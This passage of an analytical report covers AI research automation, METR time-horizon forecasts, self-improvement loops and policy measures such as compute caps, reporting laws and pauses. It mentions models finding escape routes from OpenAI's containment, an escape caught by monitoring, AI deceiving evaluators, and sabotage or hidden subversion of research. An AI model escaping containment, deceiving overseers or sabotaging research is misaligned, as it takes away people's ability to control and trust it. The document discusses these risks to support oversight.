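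People outside OpenAI may now see more of this work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce assess OpenAI's models and monitoring from inside the company. These research organisations can look at evidence that a public report would leave out, although the arrangement still depends on OpenAI's cooperation.

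### Can AI speed up oversight too?

If AI speeds up all research, safety research should benefit too, but Lermen expects it to benefit less than capabilities research. An agent trying to improve how well a model programs can run the code and get a score. On the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the best models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. No comparable test shows whether a model is honest when nobody is watching. Researchers also disagree about what some safety goals mean, such as how a model should act when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions.

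If AI speeds up work on dangerous abilities more than it speeds up safety research, the time available to prepare safeguards could disappear, even if safety research becomes much faster. Suppose a dangerous ability is 24 months away and the safeguard against it needs 12 months of research. If AI makes work on the ability ten times as fast and work on the safeguard three times as fast, the ability arrives after 2.4 months and the safeguard after 4.

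Some safety work can be scored, such as the weak-to-strong problem, on which Anthropic's agents far outperformed two human researchers. Security is also promising. OpenAI has used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The models found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated, giving engineers specific weaknesses to repair. Chan and colleagues think AI could help defences keep pace with threats in largely digital fields such as computer security.

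Weston and Foerster, researchers at Meta, propose "co-improvement", which means building AI to do research with people rather than replace them. Developers would measure how well a model works with human researchers and train it to improve at this, just as they now train models to program. People and AI would choose problems, design experiments and analyse failures together, and the people would learn from the work too. At each step, people would have a chance to change the direction of the research.

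Weston and Foerster argue that this would be faster as well as safer, because AI isn't yet mature enough to improve itself without help. The argument about speed was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Human judgement still adds something, since Claude's suggestions were usually worse when Anthropic's researchers had already chosen well, but human review also slows the company down. If people come to take up more time than they save, a company that keeps them in every step will need some reason other than speed, such as a safety rule that its competitors also follow. Weston and Foerster expect the process to end with a superintelligence that can improve itself. Their proposal would give people more influence over that system and a better understanding of it, but would not keep them essential to AI research.

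Byrnes doubts that AI can solve the central problem of alignment for us. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that a misaligned AI would not care whether a solution worked. At best it would try to impress the people judging it, and people have often been impressed by mistaken ideas about alignment. At worst it would try to deceive them. He welcomes help from today's language models, but expects them to remain productivity tools rather than become independent researchers.

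His objection is strongest where people can't check the answer, as with a theory of how to make a superintelligence trustworthy. It is weaker for a gap in containment, because engineers can reproduce the break-in and test the repair. But this only checks the gaps that a model reports. To find out whether it has left any out, they need other models, their own tests, or people who still understand the system well enough to look.

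## How reliable are forecasts of the transition?

Companies and governments need forecasts because a safeguard that takes two years to build has to be well under way before the oversight window opens. Every forecast assumes that something will stay the same, and which assumption is most likely to fail depends on how human-level AI arrives.

On the training route, developers can predict the loss of a large run from smaller ones, but they can't predict individual skills nearly as well. On the human-led route, forecasters extend a trend in test scores or efficiency, and their errors grow in proportion to how far ahead they look. If they expect a given level of ability in two years and progress is 20% slower, the forecast is wrong by six months.

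Forecasts of a self-improving loop are much more sensitive to error, because each advance changes the speed of the next. A small error about the strength of the loop can move the predicted date from next year to the 2030s, or to never. If Byrnes is right that human-level AI needs a new method, there is no trend to extend, because today's trends describe a different kind of system. Data on language models do little to narrow his guess of 5 to 25 years.

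### How METR measures a time horizon

Many forecasts made in 2026 rely on METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025) introduced the metric. It measures the difficulty of the task rather than how long the model works, so a model with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task much sooner than a person would.

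METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so two people who need two hours and eight hours give a task length of four hours. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

chance of success = σ(a − b·log₂ t)

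Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, a is higher for more capable models, b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Ho and colleagues' ability scale. The horizon is the t at which the model has a 50% chance of success. If b is 0.7, a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds about 80% of the time on one-hour tasks and 20% of the time on 16-hour tasks.

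The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ a lot. When GPT-5 had a measured horizon of about two and a quarter hours, it solved about a third of the tasks near that length on every attempt and failed another third every time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and a program can score them. The people whose times set the task lengths were new to each task, so a one-week horizon corresponds to a week's work by a new freelancer. An employee who knows the project might need much less time.

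### From seven months to less than four

METR's original data showed the horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and found the same long-run figure, 196 days. But the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The horizon grows 3.6-fold a year at the slowest of these rates and 17-fold at the fastest. METR updated the measure again in November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

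Part of the change came from the new test tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. This made the line between them steeper, although the models had not changed.

Equal steps on METR's scale may also not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading models moved through that range between 2023 and early 2025, which probably made progress look faster than it was. The easier range can't explain the growth since then.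 The best horizon rose from about five hours in late 2025 to about a working week in 2026, nearly three doublings in about a year, although METR measured the two figures on different sets of tasks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) is the most useful check for forecasters, and it allows for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, all the models' horizons shift together and the slope stays the same. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 moves a forecast date by just over four months. A bias that grew with task length would be worse, for example if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks. Nobody outside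 METR can test for that with the public data.

Even a well-measured trend can end. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. While that share is small, a company can use ten times as much computing for reinforcement learning without buying many more chips. Once the share is large, that amount can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The November update shows no sign of the slowdown yet.

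### Where the tests run out

To find a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails. If a model passes nearly everything, the results show that its horizon is long but not how long. In January 2026, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest.

Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, going from the low end of that interval to the high end would take 13 months. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

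*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November update, raised the limit on measurable horizons by adding much longer tasks. But measuring how long people take still gets more expensive as tasks get longer. Three people who each attempt a one-month task use three months of skilled work, and some may fail. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, models will go from week-long to month-long tasks in a little over seven months, and METR would need to prepare and time the next set of tasks before then.

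### High scores and ordinary work

The new tasks also include work that a program can't score. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Three or four such grades are too few to extrapolate, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

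*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) most directly criticizes forecasts that rely on time horizons. Naam compares them with data that OpenAI and Google have published on work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizon forecasters would infer from a model's benchmark scores is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. For the *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are above 100.

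A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would put real work 18 months behind the benchmark if both improved at the same rate. But Naam finds that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the lag will keep growing, and forecasters won't be able to correct for it by adding a fixed number of months to their dates. Four months is a short record, and staff may give models harder assignments as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Still, the comparison shows that a one-week horizon on METR's tasks is poor evidence that a company could leave a model alone with a week of the company's research.

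The difference matters less for forecasts of AI research than for forecasts of the whole economy, because much of AI research is programming that a machine can check. But it matters a great deal for forecasts of full automation, which also requires the judgement that AI systems lacked on the November tasks.

### What a small error does to a loop

Once AI systems do all the research, the forecast depends mainly on r, the returns to research effort. Chan and colleagues calculate that with r at about 1.4, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. The table below is a new calculation with their equation, not a published forecast. It varies only r, keeping β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, at 1.01 and the time for the first doubling of software quality at 4.5 months.

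Each doubling takes q times as long as the one before, where q = 2^(−1.01(r − 1)). Progress is ten times as fast when the doublings have shrunk to a tenth of their original length, so

months to a tenfold pace = 4.5 × (1 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − q)

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months to a tenfold pace | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 107% | never | – |
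| 1.1 | 93% | 60 | 8 billion-fold |
| 1.2 | 87% | 31 | 90,000-fold |
| 1.39 | 76% | 17 | 350-fold |
| 1.9 | 53% | 9 | 13-fold |

The result is most sensitive to r when r is close to 1. Lowering r from 1.9 to 1.8 delays the tenfold pace by less than a month, but lowering it from 1.2 to 1.1 delays it by 29 months. An error in the starting pace is much less serious. If the first doubling took nine months instead of 4.5, every date in the table would be twice as far away.

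The last column gives another reason to doubt the slower cases. With r at 1.2, software has to become 90,000 times better before progress reaches the tenfold pace. That is about four times the entire improvement that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its limits. Because a weak loop needs more improvement to reach the tenfold pace, it is more likely to run into those limits first.

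The published estimates of r are far too imprecise to choose between the rows. Ho and Whitfill's 90% intervals for three subfields of AI research are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. In the same calculation, the first interval gives a range from never to about eight months, the second from never to about six months, and the third, which is for language models, from seven years to five months. None of these figures accounts for a shortage of chips for experiments. Anyone who gives a precise date for an intelligence explosion is therefore relying heavily on judgement about the loop, however good the trend leading up to it is.

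### The record so far

Recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

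Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates for Anthropic appeared earlier, had a similar experience. In January she predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours, but by early March she thought this forecast was much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In November METR reported a time horizon of a working week, or about 40 hours, which was within her range but near the top.

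The best-known aggressive forecast, *AI 2027*, erred in the other direction. It describes AI research becoming automated, and superintelligence following, in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its numerical predictions with events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. At those rates, two years of predicted progress take 2.7 to 3.1 years. That is a respectable result for such a specific forecast, but it covers only the early part of the scenario, before the feedback loop becomes strong.

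All of these tests are about benchmarks, revenue and other quantities that change gradually. Somebody who predicted a benchmark score well has shown some understanding of the trend, but nobody has a record of predicting what happens when AI takes over the research.

### What forecasters expect now

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. Several of them have since regularly revised their forecasts as the AI Futures Project, and the dates have moved considerably. At the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had a median of late 2029 for an "automated coder", an AI so useful for coding that a company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using it. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median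 to mid-2028.

Some of that change came from new measurements and some from judgement. Kokotajlo had assumed an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. At his estimate of four months per doubling, this cut alone brings the date forward by about six months. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, which avoids that problem but depends on estimates that may be biased.

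The largest revision came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of reaching that point before 2029 at 50%. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

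METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast, METR's central estimate according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its effect on the pace is

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

or about 1.7-fold. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even their most aggressive model had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance by November.

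Lifland and colleagues responded to the surprise mostly by changing their forecast rather than doubting the measurement. They tried several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use the same METR report or Anthropic's own data. METR, which had to withhold most of its evidence, called the 80% figure a guess. If AI accounted for only 30% of the increase, the AI-driven speedup would be about 1.3-fold, and much of the case for moving the date to 2027 would disappear.

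Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that AI research and development will happen without people by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues, who include Clark, extend METR's recent trend and tentatively expect AI systems to complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. A system could do that and still need people to choose the projects, so this projection doesn't imply Clark's prediction. Clark has information that outsiders lack, but he also leads a company whose value depends partly on such expectations.

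Other forecasters expect a far longer wait. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel about when AI will outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming it happens this century. Different definitions don't explain the gap with the AI Futures Project, because the Project's white-collar milestone requires AI to beat top experts and is, if anything, harder. The panel's dates are probably too late, since it answered before METR's report and superforecasters have recently underestimated the speed of AI progress. But the panel's milestone requires AI to succeed in every occupation, and poor results on judgement and ordinary company work give some reason to expect the last ones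 to take time.

### Where researchers disagree

Interviews show more of the reasoning behind forecasts than the forecast dates do. Severin Field interviewed 25 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and three American universities. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that 20 of them ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They accepted that AI can improve AI development but disagreed mainly about whether the improvements would compound, and 16 expressed some doubt that they would.

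Of the 21 people who clearly addressed the path to automation, 12 expected current scaling trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. The most common reason for doubt was that general intelligence might need a breakthrough, for instance in memory, creativity or research taste (the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing). Some thought AI needed a better way to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Research taste is hard to train because even experienced people can't reliably recognise an important idea in advance, so there are no reliable correct answers to train on. Those who were optimistic about scaling thought great ideas differed only in degree from what models already do.

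In interviews with 25 people, researchers at AI companies tended to expect recursive self-improvement sooner than academics did. Interviewees suggested that people who believe in it are more likely to join the companies, that company staff have watched progress exceed expectations, and that companies have a financial reason to exaggerate. Seeing progress from inside is a reason to give company researchers' forecasts more weight, but self-selection and financial incentives are reasons to give them less. The interviews can't show how large each effect is, and the sample is too small to represent the field. Since then, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement warning that their companies "could be close to automating AI research".

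Field's interviewees also expected companies to keep their best systems private. Of the 20 who discussed what companies would do with models capable of AI research, only four expected a public release. A company may gain more by keeping a model that speeds up research than by selling it. If companies did keep these models private, public benchmarks would lag behind the technology, and forecasts that depend on them would be least reliable when AI research was accelerating.

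### Early signs of each route

Forecasters can rely less on dates by deciding in advance what signs to expect on each of the three routes. They can also decide what would reveal a new method, which could arrive by any of these routes.

| Source of progress | Early sign | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Training with today's methods | One saved copy of a model has an ability that the previous copy lacked, with the same code and training procedure | A better scaffold or more generous test conditions |
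| Human-led | Gains follow identifiable ideas, and several companies reach similar levels within months | Ideas that AI systems found or tested |
| A new method | A small system learns unfamiliar tasks from far less experience than a language model needs | Success in one narrow field, as with board games |
| Self-modification | Progress keeps accelerating while staff and chips grow no faster than before | A one-time gain from coding agents, or a change in the benchmarks |

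For the training route, a company can test saved copies of the model under identical conditions and compare models that share a recipe but differ in compute. If a larger model scores well above the trend set by smaller ones, something new has appeared with scale. If a model with the same compute but a new recipe scores higher, the improvement came from the code or data, and the company should be able to tell from its records whether a person or an AI system proposed the change.

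A new method would need a different kind of test, because its first versions might score badly on every standard benchmark. Researchers would have to measure how quickly a system learns something unfamiliar, and repeat the test on different kinds of tasks. Rapid learning in a weak system would be an important warning, though according to Byrnes few people would be looking for it.

For self-modification, Chan and colleagues propose tracking both the share of research contributions made by AI systems and the pace of algorithmic progress. Both measures are necessary, since AI could do most of the work without speeding it up, and progress could speed up because a company had bought more chips. Field's interviewees described another sign, that research results improve when people stop supervising. A company could test this by running matched projects with and without human direction, as long as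 it also checked the unsupervised results for cheating and hidden faults.

The strength of the loop determines how soon anyone could recognise it. With r at 1.2, the first three doublings of software quality take 11.8 months, compared with 13.5 if progress were steady. Current measurements could easily miss a difference this small, but about 19 months would remain before the tenfold pace. With r at 1.9, the second doubling takes a little over half as long as the first, which would be much easier to see. The second doubling ends just before the seven-month mark, and the tenfold pace arrives less than two months later.

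## Which measures could lengthen the window?

Compute caps, waiting periods and pauses can give people more usable time by slowing AI development, which delays the point of no return. Reporting rules, audits and emergency powers can also help by reducing the time people need to detect a problem, decide and act. Few of these measures work on every route, because regulators need something to observe, and a huge training run is much easier to observe than a small group with a new idea.

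### Rules based on computing power

A frontier training run needs a data centre full of chips for months, so a rule can apply to it before anyone knows what the finished model will be able to do. This makes compute a practical basis for limiting the route that relies on today's training methods. Limits on compute would also cover much of the human-led route, where most new ideas lead to another large training run.

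A California bill would cap the share of its compute that a very large developer may spend on frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill, SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on December 7, 2026. It would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The cap would start in April 2027, but the bill doesn't yet give a percentage.

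In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill, and they have advised one of its co-sponsors. They hope it could add a year or so to the window, an estimate they call quite optimistic. One weakness is that each developer could choose how to count its operations and which chips to assign to research. Independent checks of the reported figures would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect.

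The method Byrnes expects would fall far below any such threshold, including California's. His guess implies it would need about 2 × 10²² operations at most. A rule that covered it would have to reach people who experiment with toy models and publish their code. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes calls that "a hell of an ask" and thinks it so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. He also worries that campaigns against language models help the wrong people, because researchers who want to replace language models can present their own work as safer.

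Greenblatt replied that the first version may be inefficient. If it needed a thousand times as much compute as Byrnes guesses, it would take about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and just exceed the threshold. A regulator might then learn of the method at the start, but would lose track of it as researchers made it more efficient.

### Models that a company never releases

Rules that apply when a company releases a model can protect the public from a dangerous product. They do much less about self-modification, because a company can use a model in its own research for months before releasing it, or never release it, as most of Field's interviewees expected.

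State laws already go somewhat further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to assess catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. But Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either cover internal AI research inadequately or don't specify which indicators companies must report.

Neither law has a way to check that companies follow their own safety plans, as policy writer Dean Ball points out in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. Within 24 hours of OpenAI releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a campaign group accused the company of breaking SB 53, and no trusted body existed to settle the dispute. Ball compares this to companies publishing accounts that nobody audits. He wants private auditors under federal oversight, but warns that they could become too close to the industry or let their audits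 become a formality.

### Legal deadlines and the pace of change

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Starting January 1, 2027, New York will give them 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The maximum fine equals about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

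In Chan and colleagues' model, software quality currently doubles every 4.5 months, so it improves by about 8% in 15 days and 1.5% in 72 hours. By the ninth doubling after full automation, it would nearly double in 15 days and improve by about 14% in 72 hours. A report filed within New York's 72-hour deadline would still give officials fairly current information, while one filed at the end of California's 15 days would describe software about half as good as the company's latest.

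Neither reporting deadline is short enough to help stop an incident in progress. OpenAI's monitoring took minutes rather than days to catch the escape in September. Incident reports are more useful for showing governments a pattern across companies, but a company can report only what it has noticed.

Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). If the seven-and-a-half-month window on the self-modification route opened at a random point in the year, the next audit would be six months away on average. Earlier audits could still improve a company's habits, but annual audits would be a poor source of early warning.

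### Fourteen indicators of automation

Reporting is most useful for self-modification, where nearly all the evidence is inside companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators. Some measure how much of the research AI does and how fast AI is improving. Others measure the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

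| Indicator | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Work that AI could soon take over |
| Results of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Whether people still improve the result |
| Sabotage that AI carries out on instruction | How much of it the company's oversight catches |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | How much oversight the models need |
| Compute needed for a fixed score | The pace of progress |
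| Staff surveys | Whether AI helps safety teams as much as other teams |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI influences choices such as launching a training run |
| How researchers spend their time | A shift from doing research to checking AI's work |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Mistakes that got past review |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | A growing need for oversight |
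| Number and performance of researchers | How many people remain who could oversee the work |
| Distribution of compute | A shift towards running AI researchers |
| Compute's share of research spending | Machines replacing labour |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | How much authority AI already has |

Single indicators can mislead. The number of researchers might rise until shortly before full automation, because AI makes each person more productive. A low count of subversion attempts could mean that models rarely attempt subversion or that they hide their attempts.

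Combining indicators helps to estimate how much sabotage an AI attempts. Suppose a company tests its oversight by telling an AI to attempt sabotage, and catches 80% of the attempts. If it also records eight real attempts in a quarter, the true number is probably about ten. If it had caught only 40% in the test, the true number would probably be about 20. This assumes that real sabotage is as easy to detect as the staged kind, which may be too optimistic.

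Companies already publish a few of these figures, such as the results of Anthropic's staff survey, but they choose what to publish and when. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with totals for the whole industry. It suggests starting with AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of compute and compute's share of spending. Confidential reports would let officials see the kind of evidence METR had to leave out of its public assessment of Anthropic. This would shorten the time to detection, but governments would still need the power to act.

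### What governments could do with the information

Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Economists need those figures to estimate the returns to research effort, r, more precisely. The group also suggests that outside evaluators test models before a company uses them internally, or that supervisors work inside the company, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants.

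Their list also includes ways to slow the loop. Governments could require adequate monitoring before automated research continues, or limit how far capabilities may rise in a given period. They could arrange with data centre operators to pause particular research jobs, and require some automated research to run on isolated networks.

Other proposals would cut the time needed to decide and act. Governments could write emergency plans, rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games and use AI in their own policy work. Countries could reduce the danger of conflict by sharing information about incidents and negotiating limits on destabilising systems. Governments could also fund safety research and medical defences against biological attacks, both of which would help whichever route came first.

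*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a two-day workshop of 20 experts, recommends that a company have two safeguards in place by the time AI agents automate most of its research and engineering. People at the company should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models. They should also have tools to detect agents that misuse large amounts of compute, for instance to start an unauthorised training run.

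The paper puts that point where doing without AI agents would reduce a company's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. Anthropic has probably passed it. If its research staff were right that AI made them four times as productive, losing AI would cut their output by three-quarters. Losing half the staff would cut it by about half, if output is proportional to headcount. Staff may have overestimated the gain, but anything above twofold would still put Anthropic past that point.

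The other two safeguards are reporting to governments and security. Both should be in place before AI agents can improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little human help and less than a hundred times the compute used for frontier training. "Catastrophic" here means able to cause tens of millions of deaths or disrupt key government institutions. Developers should quickly tell their home governments about new catastrophic risks, including those from internal models. Their security should be strong enough to stop both well-funded attackers and the AI itself from taking the software. A stolen model matters on every route because whoever holds it can keep improving it outside the rules.

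Clymer and colleagues warned that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a developer that began when the paper came out in April 2025 would not be ready before spring 2027. The recommendations are also voluntary.

### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress had proposed three serious frontier AI bills by December 4, 2026, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

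Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so it would mainly affect products. Both bills would rely on independent organisations to verify the models.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on self-modification. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, its only Republican backer, have published it as a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the agency could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

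A limit on growth needs an agreed measure of growth, which would be hard to establish. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. If a law had allowed 1.5 times that pace, Anthropic could have been well within the limit or at nearly twice the limit. A limit on inputs, such as compute, would be easier to enforce but would not cover progress from better software.

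The draft's biggest weakness is the delay before most of its measures start. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in that time, from a working week to nearly eight months of work. In Chan and colleagues' example, the tenfold pace arrives 17 months after full automation, so a law passed on the day of full automation would take full effect a month too late.

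The emergency power could fill part of the gap. The sponsors intend it for models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But officials would have to recognise that danger without the evaluators and reports that the rest of the law would later provide.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. This is a large change from June, when a draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills in the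 next Congress.

The White House can move faster. Its Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

Under a speed limit it set for itself, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models, and the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei, its CEO, proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model until at least January to address safety and security concerns (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026).

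A fixed wait slows development proportionally more as the loop gets faster. If each new model takes three months, a 14-day wait adds about 15% to the cycle and a 90-day wait doubles it. If the cycle shrinks to one month, a 14-day wait adds nearly half and a 90-day wait makes it four times as long. The real slowdown would be smaller, because the company can continue its research with older models during the wait. Evaluators would get the same number of days with each new model, however fast research became.

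California's SB 27 would make such a wait compulsory for very large developers, but it does not yet specify how long the wait would be. During the wait, a developer could still train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. The rule exempts models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations, and Lifland and colleagues expect companies to use new small models while they wait for the large ones.

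How much this exemption matters depends on how quickly small models catch up. To match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, one just under the threshold must be about ten times as efficient. That would take about 15 months at the sixfold yearly gain Ho and colleagues estimated, so a large model that had finished a three-month wait would still be better than the small one. It would take less than seven months at a 60-fold yearly gain, the highest catch-up rate MIRI found. The exemption is therefore a bigger problem for a long wait than for a short one, unless efficiency is now improving even faster. Startups could also do research with the newest large models without waiting, and their results might reach the developer.

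Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Six weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for laws with outside testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits. The next bill Anthropic supports will be a better guide to its position than either document.

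### A pause that others can check

Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic says it would be good for the world to have the option. But it offers to join a pause only if the pause can be verified, so its position is compatible with Amodei's as long as nobody can verify one.

Under Anthropic's conditions for a pause, several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and the chips they use have many other uses. Countries have built inspection systems for weapons, as under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but Anthropic points out that these systems and the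 trust behind them took decades to develop.

A simple calculation shows how good detection would have to be. Suppose that continuing in secret is worth G to a developer if nobody notices, that getting caught costs L, and that p is the chance of getting caught. Cheating pays when

(1 − p) × G > p × L

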